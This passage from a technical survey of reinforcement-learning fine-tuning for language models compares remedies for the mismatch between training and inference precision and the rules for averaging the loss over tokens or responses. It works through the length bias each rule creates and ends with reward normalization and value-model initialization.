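where $p_t$ is the training software's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the disagreement measured in log-odds. For the same disagreement, $e^{\varepsilon_t}=3$, a token with $p_t=0.1$ has a weight of 2.8 and a token with $p_t=0.99$ has a weight of 1.02. A cap of 2 changes only the first. They propose the cap $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$ instead, which tightens as confidence rises. With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, neither token in the example quite reaches its cap.

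Raising small weights toward 1 is much more dangerous than capping large ones. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues did both, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.8% to 6.0%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. A programmer who clips the weights to a symmetric range around 1 could make this mistake without noticing.

### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that developers should reduce the mismatch itself. Like BF16, FP16 has 16 bits, but it uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range. In FP16, the next value above 1 is about 1.001, and the earlier rounding example gives the same answer in either order. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

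The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Since the model can sometimes solve each problem before training, a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on these training problems. The test ran in two frameworks, verl and Oat.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
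| GRPO, truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| GRPO, masked response weights | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient, response weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, the FP16 run reached 39% and the stable BF16 run 34%. When everything ran in FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically, so some apparent differences between them under BF16 came from how well each tolerated rounding errors.

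In a further experiment, training in BF16 but generating in 32-bit precision also made the run stable, which supports the claim that precision was the cause. Generation became almost three times slower, though. Qi and colleagues add that correction weights fix only the gradient. Training still optimizes the policy as the training software computes it, which differs from the policy users get from the generation software.

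FP16 has a smaller range than BF16. Its smallest normal value is about 0.00006, so small gradients can round to zero unless the program multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterward. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that FP16 weights with automatic loss scaling produced invalid gradients in its setup, while BF16 weights did not.

### A reference run without mismatch

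Reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons, so a collapse in a run with mismatch doesn't prove that mismatch caused it. The 2026 zero-mismatch study removed the mismatch with VeXact, a generation program that uses the same model code and kernels as the training software. VeXact also adds numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, so its log-probabilities match the training software's bit for bit.

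The first comparison used REINFORCE, which makes a single update per batch and has no clip to obscure the effect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Only the generation software differed, so this is the clearest evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

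The second comparison used GRPO with four minibatches per batch and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to near zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it declined to about 0.4 and stayed there. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other seeds and with a Llama model.

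Recomputation fails because the ratio leaves out the distribution that produced the tokens. Bypass has the right denominator, but its gradients still come from the training software. The study suggests that some updates rely on rounding in that software and don't carry over to generation. In the first ten steps of a smaller test with vLLM, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, while none did with VeXact.

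Under recomputation, the usual KL estimate between the current and old policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, because the training software computed the values for both policies. Qi and colleagues tracked the difference between the training and generation software and found that it grew before every collapse. Developers should therefore log that difference separately from the KL estimate.

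Corrections could come close to the VeXact run. The best combination truncated token weights and rejected whole responses with a large accumulated mismatch. Rejection worked better with $k_t$ than with the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the generation software's, which also includes changes from ordinary learning. Without a reference run, a developer has no principled way to choose the thresholds.

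### Disagreements about cause and remedy

Researchers disagree about how much precision explains. Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, with three seeds each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on grade-school problems.

| Model | No correction | FP16 | Fixed cap | Masked tokens | Confidence-based cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
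| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

FP16 raised scores by at most 0.3 points, no more than the variation between seeds, but Qi and colleagues found clear gains from it on a base version of the same 30-billion-parameter model. The two results may be compatible, because much of FP16's advantage in their main test came from preventing collapse. The uncorrected runs in the table all finished above their starting models, so there was no collapse to prevent. FP16 also can't guarantee that both programs select the same experts.

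DeepSeek addresses routing directly by recording the experts chosen during generation and making the training software use the same ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this crucial for stability and says DeepSeek has done it since an early-2025 model.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) rejects numerical precision as the main explanation. It treats mismatch as an optimization problem and proposes scheduling the learning rate to solve it. It cites earlier work and its own ablation to report that neither FP16 nor a 32-bit output layer prevents collapse. According to Qi and colleagues, that earlier work tested only the output layer, so the paper's only evidence against FP16 is the ablation. A lower learning rate could help even if rounding starts the problem, because each biased update would move the policy less.

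The right correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. In asynchronous training, generation continues with old weights while training moves on, which adds a second gap. Li and colleagues separate the two exactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}}_{\text{change in weights}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

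The experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, with three runs per setting. One sampler ran in FP8 with current weights, and the other ran in BF16 but kept its initial weights throughout. Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the average push that causes drift. With matching software and weights, the model reached 46.5%.

| Correction | FP8 sampler | Old weights |
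|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering did best with the FP8 sampler but did worse than truncated weights with the old sampler. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical difference with the FP8 sampler stayed about constant, so centering could remove most of its effect. With the old sampler, the gap in weights grew with each update, and the resulting bias enlarged the next gap. PPO's clip is meant to limit a similar but smaller gap that opens when PPO makes several updates on one batch.

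There is no agreed level of safe mismatch. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that two reinforcement learning methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times the mismatch of ordinary vLLM, while distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token and there is no reward, tolerated more than 200 times. Yet in the zero-mismatch study, the mismatch of ordinary vLLM was enough to ruin long runs. Marek and Ryabinin found that uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps with mild quantization. Test length matters because the 30-billion-parameter REINFORCE run looked healthy until step 280, and the main distillation runs lasted only 200 steps.

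The evidence favors some form of correction when generation uses FP8. Qiu and colleagues matched BF16 accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model by truncating importance weights at 2, and accuracy dropped without the weights. Gu and colleagues instead ran the training forward pass in the same low precision as generation. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this scored 51.2%, compared with 45.7% when only generation used low precision and 52.1% with BF16 throughout.

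None of these comparisons used a reward model trained on human preferences. In RLHF, mismatch can also distort the KL penalty. If the policy's log-probabilities come from an FP8 generator and the reference model's come from the training software, a mismatch of 0.02 nats per token with $\beta=0.05$ lowers the reward by about 0.05 for a 53-token summary and by 1.0 for a 1,000-token answer. Computing both in the training software avoids this error.

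### Testing that the ratio equals 1

Developers can also test language models with the ICLR Blog Track post's check that every probability ratio equals 1 before the first update. The errors this check can detect depend on where the old log-probabilities come from.

| Fault | Ratio with recomputation | Ratio with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Training code ignores temperature | 1 | 0.93 and 2.2 in the example |
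| Training code ignores top-p | 1 | 0.96 in the example |
| Dropout is on | varies around 1 | varies around 1 |
| Kernels or expert routing differ | 1 | mostly near 1, with rare large errors |

A program that trains on recomputed log-probabilities should therefore also compare them with the recorded ones. The ratios won't be exactly 1 when generation uses separate software, and an average can hide a few tokens with large deviations, so the log should include the largest deviation and the share of tokens outside the clip range. Recomputed ratios can also differ slightly from 1 if the two passes use different batch sizes. The check should be repeated because the mismatch can grow during training or change after a software update. Qiu and colleagues saw it rise steadily in a mixture-of-experts model, in both BF16 and FP8.

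The bypass column assumes that the recorded log-probabilities include the temperature and any truncation. Some generation software can report log-probabilities computed before those steps. If the training code also ignores the temperature, the two errors match, so every ratio is 1 and the test misses both. The test also can't detect a wrong reward, a wrong advantage or a loss mask that covers the wrong tokens, because none of these is used to compute the ratio.

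A developer can check the training software's probabilities without relying on the recorded values by sampling the first response token for one prompt 1,000 times and comparing the frequencies with those probabilities. In the two-token example, the more likely token would appear about 946 times, while training code that ignores the temperature would predict 881. Chance alone would typically shift the count by about 10.

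## Averaging the loss over tokens or over responses

After computing a probability ratio and an advantage for every sampled token, the program combines thousands of per-token terms into a single loss. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the averaging rule determines how much a long response counts compared with a short one. All the experiments in this section use verifiable rewards.

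### Four rules

Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of response $i$, computed with the response's advantage $\hat A_i$. Suppose a group has $G$ responses, response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and the whole group has $N$ tokens. The original GRPO uses sequence averaging, DAPO uses token averaging, and Dr. GRPO uses constant-length averaging:

$$J_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t} \qquad J_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t} \qquad J_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{G\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t}$$

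The constant $L$ doesn't depend on how long the responses were. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests setting it to the limit on response length, and notes that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient. If a developer raises the limit partway through a run and $L$ with it, the scale of the loss changes too.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, proposed a fourth rule. It averages over tokens separately among the $k$ responses with positive advantages and among the $G-k$ with negative ones. It then weights each average by the number of responses on that side:

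$$J_{\text{bal}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\in S_+}\sum_t \phi_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\in S_-}\sum_t \phi_{i,t}$$

Here $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the two sets of responses, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are their token counts. If all responses have the same length, the four rules differ by at most a constant factor.

Readers can't infer the averaging rule from the algorithm's name, since *Tricks or Traps?* writes even the PPO objective with a division by response length.

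### One group, worked through

For a group with one correct response of 10 tokens and two wrong responses of 100 and 300 tokens, each token has the following weight in the loss before it is multiplied by the advantage, with $L=300$.

| Rule | Correct, 10 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 1/30 | 1/300 | 1/900 |
| Token averaging | 1/410 | 1/410 | 1/410 |
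| Constant-length averaging | 1/900 | 1/900 | 1/900 |
| Balanced aggregation | 1/30 | 1/600 | 1/600 |

With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.71. The next table shows the weights multiplied by these advantages, per token and in thousandths. The percentages are each response's share of the group's total weight, with all weights taken in absolute value.

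| Rule | Correct, 10 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | +47.1 (50%) | −2.36 (25%) | −0.79 (25%) |
| Token averaging | +3.45 (5%) | −1.72 (24%) | −1.72 (71%) |
| Constant-length averaging | +1.57 (5%) | −0.79 (24%) | −0.79 (71%) |
| Balanced aggregation | +47.1 (50%) | −1.18 (12.5%) | −1.18 (37.5%) |

Sequence averaging gives the short correct response as much weight as both wrong ones together, while under token averaging the longest wrong response outweighs everything else. These shares are only coefficients, and the size of the gradient also depends on how much each token's log-probability changes with the model's parameters.

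Token averaging and constant-length averaging give the same shares within a group, so *Balanced Aggregation* treats Dr. GRPO as a form of token averaging. The two methods differ between groups. If another prompt's responses total 4,100 tokens instead of 410, token averaging within each group gives both prompts the same total weight before advantages are applied, while constant-length averaging gives the longer group ten times as much. Dr. GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Omitting this step shrinks all three advantages here by the same factor, so the shares don't change.

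### Which way the length bias points

The direction of the bias follows from the gradient. When every probability ratio is 1, the update moves the policy along

$$g = \sum_i w_i\,\hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight per token from the first table. A policy gradient that maximizes the average of some score $f(y)$ has the same form, with $f(y_i)$ in place of $w_i\hat A_i$. The averaging rule therefore acts as if it changed the score of each response to $w_i\hat A_i$.

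Under sequence averaging, this effective score is proportional to $\hat A_i/T_i$. For a wrong response with an advantage of −0.71, the score is −0.0071 at 100 tokens and −0.0024 at 300. The longer response scores higher, so the update favors long wrong responses over short ones. For a correct response with an advantage of 1.41, the score is 0.141 at 10 tokens and 0.071 at 20, so the update favors short correct responses.

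Constant-length averaging removes both preferences because it divides every advantage by the same number. Token averaging nearly removes them, but the weight still depends on a response's length because the response's own tokens are part of $N$. If the 300-token response had 600 tokens, the weight would fall from 1/410 to 1/710. This effect is small in a large group, but in a group of one, token averaging and sequence averaging are identical.

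Balanced aggregation has a similar weakness when one side contains a single response. In the example, the lone correct response has a weight of 1/30, the same as under sequence averaging, so the preference for short correct responses remains. A hard prompt with one correct response out of 16 would have the same problem.

Token averaging gives every token the same weight, so the total penalty on a wrong response grows with its length. Sequence averaging spreads a fixed penalty over more tokens as the response gets longer. Verma's 2026 guide reverses this, saying that token averaging dilutes the penalty on long wrong answers, and it recommends sequence averaging when responses grow but accuracy stays flat. A developer who followed this advice would introduce the bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

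*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the derivation. It describes an effect in the same direction and compares two supervised methods on sampled responses. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, which suggests that the incorrect responses cause some of the growth in length.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, came across an extreme case while trying to reproduce a method for shortening responses. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained only on the eight shortest, which gave the other eight a weight of zero in the loss. Responses still grew longer than in a DAPO baseline on both models tested. They suggest that the filter also removed long wrong responses, so the policy never received a penalty for them.

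### When the longer side dominates

Token averaging has a different problem. For rewards of 0 and 1, *Balanced Aggregation* rewrites the objective as

$$J_{\text{token}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms without their advantages. In the example the average lengths are 10 and 200, so the wrong side has 20 times the weight. If the correct responses were longer, the correct side would dominate instead.

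Constant-length averaging has the same imbalance, yet without the division by the standard deviation its gradient is, on average, proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. The imbalance therefore isn't a bias in the statistical sense, although Huang, Zeng and colleagues call it one. The excess negative weight cancels out over many samples, but not exactly within a single batch, so it adds noise. It can also do more harm when the program makes several updates on one batch, because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently.

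Wrong responses are often longer than correct ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found that wrong responses were much longer and dominated the gradient under token averaging. Small changes to the advantages then destabilized training. When the researchers also loosened the lower clipping limit for high-entropy tokens, those tokens lost probability quickly, entropy collapsed and responses became shorter.

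Their remedy keeps token averaging but changes the advantage. The program copies each response's reward to all its tokens, then computes the mean and standard deviation over tokens instead of responses. In the example, the mean becomes 10/410, and the advantages become 6.32 for the correct response and −0.16 for the wrong ones. The responses then get 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% of the weight, as with balanced aggregation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the two methods always give the same shares within a group and differ only in how much weight each group gets. The full method scored 50.0% on average with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 47.0% for DAPO, but it also changed the sampling temperature, the advantages of individual tokens and the clipping limits, so the gain can't be attributed to the new mean and standard deviation from that comparison.

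The imbalance also changes the logged loss. When all ratios are 1, the loss is $-\sum_i w_i T_i \hat A_i$. In the example, this is 0.66 under token averaging and exactly zero under sequence averaging or balanced aggregation, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Huang, Zeng and colleagues report that the logged loss stayed far above zero under token averaging and near zero under the other two rules, and they take this as support for their theory. The pattern does confirm that wrong responses were longer, but it follows from the formula, so it isn't separate evidence that training suffered.

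### Effects on response length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both runs used questions from the MATH dataset and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses became longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing once the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were also much shorter than GRPO's on five mathematics benchmarks. The two methods differed in a similar way on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had been further pretrained on mathematics.

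The result matches the predicted direction, but the experiment removed division by length and division by the standard deviation at the same time, so it can't show how much of the change came from averaging. The paper doesn't mention repeating this comparison with different seeds.

The finding does weaken a common interpretation of earlier results. Developers who reproduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, often took growing responses as a sign that the policy was learning to reason at length. Two of those projects used PPO code that divided the loss by response length, so the averaging could have caused some of the growth.

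The same bias can shorten responses when the best ones are long. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that lists and outlines every object in an image. The reward subtracts a point for each missed object and 0.3 for each false one. In a crowded scene, a complete response can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one may be a tenth as long. At equal advantage, sequence averaging would give each token of the complete response a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one, which would discourage the policy from listing more objects. They therefore used constant-length averaging, but kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

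Length bias could also distort research on which responses are most useful for training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct responses with training only on wrong ones. Under sequence averaging, the first favors short outputs and the second favors long ones, so the two settings also differ in their pressure on length. Repeating the comparison with the averaging from Dr. GRPO produced the same performance trends.

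### Effects on accuracy

*Tricks or Traps?* compared token and sequence averaging on the pretrained and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B, using the common setup described in the section on response limits. Token averaging helped the pretrained model learn faster and reach higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. According to the paper's summary, it brought little improvement to the aligned model, but in the detailed account that model learned faster and finished with higher accuracy under sequence averaging on most datasets.

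The researchers suggest that equal token weights are unnecessary or even harmful for the aligned model because it already reasons well, but they don't test this explanation. The aligned models also gained only about two percentage points from training in the baseline experiments, which leaves little room for one averaging rule to beat another. The published curves don't show variation between seeds.

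Huang, Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Balanced Aggregation*. They used DAPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 responses per prompt, and changed only the averaging rule. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, at the best checkpoint and after all 500 steps.

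| Model and training data | Checkpoint | Sequence | Token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | best | 35.8% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| | last | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | best | 49.5% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| | last | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | best | 34.1% | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| | last | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | best | 48.1% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
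| | last | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The researchers conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, but the table supports this only loosely. Sequence averaging finished ahead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, and token averaging had the better peak for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. The choice of checkpoint can therefore reverse the ranking even for the same model and data.

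Balanced aggregation has the highest accuracy in five of the eight rows and never the lowest. Its lead over the next-best rule is 2.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k, but below 0.4 points in the other four rows. When the measure is how often at least one of eight sampled responses is correct, balanced aggregation has the lowest score for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, 1.8 points behind sequence averaging.

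Huang, Zeng and colleagues don't report repeated seeds, so gaps of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Picking the best checkpoint makes this worse because it partly selects for lucky scores. The drop in accuracy late in training is larger and more consistent. Between the best and last checkpoints, token averaging lost about 0.1 to 3 points more than sequence averaging in all four settings.

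### Variation in length within a group

Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their response lengths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, so sequence averaging weighted their tokens more unequally. Qwen3-1.7B's responses varied less, but wrong ones were longer than correct ones by a wider margin, which is when token averaging is most unbalanced. The response limits also differed, at 2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B, so the model may not be the only cause.

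Nohara and colleagues found that sequence averaging was unstable on the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured the coefficient of variation of response length, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Among responses to the same prompt, it was 1.10 for the pretrained model and 0.45 for the distilled one. Between prompts, the two models hardly differed, at 0.45 and 0.50. The variation among responses to the same prompt is the relevant measure because sequence averaging assigns weights by the inverse of length within each group.

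Another length-control method, with a different objective but the same division of each response's log-probability by its length, was also unstable on the same pretrained model, which supports the explanation. In both cases, wrong responses became much longer than correct ones.

The evidence still comes from few runs. Nohara and colleagues' main runs used FP16 and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, while their other experiments on the pretrained model used BF16 and a limit of about 8,000, so precision and the token limit may have affected the results. In the same study, a run with a length penalty failed and an identical restart succeeded, so one unstable run is weak evidence against an averaging rule.

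Length variation could also explain the result in *Tricks or Traps?*. A pretrained model often mixes very short responses with rambling ones, while a model that has already learned a reasoning format tends to write responses of more similar length. Token averaging would then help the pretrained model more. *Tricks or Traps?* doesn't report how much length varies among responses to the same prompt, so this remains a hypothesis, but a developer can measure that variation on a few hundred samples before choosing a rule.

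### Averaging and sequence-level ratios

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is easy to confuse with sequence averaging. GSPO replaces the separate probability ratio of each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

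The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a correct four-token response has ratios of 1.3, 1, 1 and 1, ordinary clipping at 1.2 removes the gradient of the first token only. GSPO computes a single ratio of 1.07 and either keeps or removes the gradient of the whole response. Because the mean stays close to 1, GSPO needs much narrower clipping limits.

This change doesn't remove the length bias. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, derive the gradient without clipping:

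$$\nabla J_{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

When $s_i=1$, this is exactly the gradient of GRPO with sequence averaging. The factor $1/T_i$ comes from the exponent in the ratio, so a programmer who checks only how the loss is averaged would miss it. The proposed method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by $T_i$ to cancel the factor.

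They compared the methods on pretrained, mixture-of-experts and vision-language models. The table gives average accuracy, and average response length in tokens where they reported it.

| Model | Benchmarks | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | four, mathematics | 37.3%, 2,611 | 41.3%, 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0%, 6,757 | 80.0%, 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | six, visual reasoning | 43.6% | 45.6% |

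The gain on the mixture-of-experts model is far larger than the gaps between averaging rules in *Balanced Aggregation*. However, the researchers report no repeated seeds, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. LUSPO also scored lower than GSPO on DynaMath, one of the visual benchmarks (24.6% against 25.9%), although the table reporting these scores lists the difference as a gain of 0.7 points.

When the vision-language model trained only on a set of visual problems, GSPO's responses became steadily shorter, while GRPO's became longer. Both methods divide by response length, so this division alone can't explain the opposite trends. Dividing by length favors shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones, and the net effect depends on whether the correct or the wrong responses have more influence. Liu, Yin and colleagues suggest that GSPO's clipping removed more wrong responses than correct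 ones, because its lower limit was tighter than its upper one, and that the remaining correct responses then dominated and pushed length down. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made GSPO's responses grow, so the reward matters as well.

Longer responses aren't always more accurate, although the researchers treat them as a sign of greater ability. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging and no length penalty, and the model scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 with responses of over 12,000 tokens. With a length penalty, it scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens.

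### PPO and short responses

Unlike these experiments, classic RLHF uses PPO with a value model that gives every token its own advantage, and its responses are often short.

When each token has its own advantage, a response is no longer uniformly good or bad. Suppose the value model's only error comes at the last token, and $\lambda=0.95$. That error has weight 1 in the last token's advantage, and the weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each earlier token. The weights add up to 8.0 over a 10-token response, 19.9 over 100 tokens, and 20.0 over 300. Under token averaging, a 300-token response therefore has almost the same total weight as a 100-token one, whereas in GRPO it would have three times as much. Under sequence averaging, it has only a third of the shorter response's total weight, so a long bad response is penalized even less.

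Real value models make errors throughout a response, so the difference will be less clear-cut in practice. It also depends on $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues show that setting $\lambda=1$ makes each advantage the full future reward minus the value prediction. An error at the end then contributes equally to every token's advantage, and the weights grow with length as they do in GRPO.

Short responses limit both effects. If one summary has 25 tokens and another has 50, sequence averaging gives each token of the shorter one twice the weight. For mathematical solutions of 500 and 8,000 tokens, the ratio is 16. OpenAI's story continuations always had 24 tokens before the program cut them at a period, so the averaging rule could hardly have mattered.

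OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens advantages within each minibatch, which shifts their mean to zero. If the code takes that mean over the same tokens as the loss, positive and negative advantages balance in total under token averaging, however long the responses are. This has much the same effect as computing GRPO's statistics over tokens.

When GRPO uses a learned reward, responses score above or below the group's average instead of being correct or wrong. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the responses with positive advantages are longer on average. Token averaging then strengthens the push toward length, while sequence averaging weakens it. The unbiased rule could in that case make responses longer, because its updates reflect the reward model's scores more accurately.

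Balanced aggregation also needs a different formula when advantages vary within each side. Huang, Zeng and colleagues replace the response counts with sums of advantages:

$$J = \frac{M_+}{G\,Z_+}\sum_{i\in S_+}\sum_t\phi_{i,t} + \frac{M_-}{G\,Z_-}\sum_{i\in S_-}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}, \qquad M_\pm=\sum_{i\in S_\pm}|\hat A_i|, \quad Z_\pm=\sum_{i\in S_\pm}|\hat A_i|\,T_i$$

This keeps the total weights of the two sides equal, but their experiments tested only verifiable rewards.

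### Checking the rule in a program

A developer can use the three-response example to check which rule a program uses. The developer sets every ratio and advantage to 1, runs the loss function, and takes its gradient with respect to each token's log-probability. Ignoring the sign, the gradient should be 1/30, 1/300 and 1/900 for tokens in the three responses under sequence averaging, or 1/410 for every token under token averaging. The test should use the program's real batching code, because splitting the group into microbatches can change these numbers.

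During training, the most useful measurement is the average length of correct and wrong responses, logged separately. If wrong responses grow while correct ones don't, sequence averaging is a likely cause. If both grow, the reward or the data may favor longer responses. With a learned reward, the program can instead compare the lengths of responses that score above and below their group's average. It should compute these lengths before filtering out any responses. In Nohara and colleagues' failed reproduction, the logged average included only the eight responses that the filter had kept, so early in training the method appeared to shorten responses.

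## Normalization, minibatches, learning-rate schedule and optimizer

After scoring the responses, the program rescales the scores, divides the responses into minibatches, and uses gradients to update the weights. The equations leave several choices open, such as which values to average and where the optimizer adds a small constant. These choices can change the size of the update and sometimes its direction.

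### Centering and scaling the scores

A reward model needs a new output layer, called a head, that turns the network's final internal state into a score. OpenAI's code draws the head's initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in that state. The 2020 summarization paper gives the standard deviation as $1/(d+1)$, which Huang and colleagues checked against the code and found to be a typo. With $d=2{,}048$, the paper's formula makes the weights about 45 times too small. The typo probably has little effect on a finished reward model because training adjusts the head.

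Training fixes only the differences between scores, so the developer has to choose the zero point afterwards. OpenAI's 2019 code rescales each score $r$ to

$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for samples from the pretrained model. If these samples average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 6 becomes 1. According to Huang and colleagues, the code does this both before and after it trains the reward model. The 2020 work only shifted the scores, so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

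If reward scores are not rescaled, their spread affects the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the 2024 reproduction, the scores on validation comparisons had a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Both runs used $\beta=0.05$, so the penalty was about 40% stronger relative to the spread of scores for the smaller model.

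The reward's zero point matters less. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards. In PPO, the value model has to learn the constant, which affects the advantages until it does.

### Where the value model starts

OpenAI's 2019 code initializes the value head to zero, so the value model first predicts 0 everywhere. The 2020 work instead initialized the value model from the trained reward model, as did Huang and colleagues in 2024.

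The summary ending "leave me alone?" shows the difference. The reward model output −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. If the value model starts with these outputs and we ignore the KL penalty, the errors $\delta_t$ at the last four tokens are as follows.

| Value model | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
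| Copy of the reward model | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.41 |

When the value network starts as a copy of the reward model, most of the credit goes to the last words, although training never adjusted the reward model's outputs at those positions. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that this initialization can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce drift. Any benefit probably comes from what the network's inner layers have learned about the text, because its first predictions are far off.

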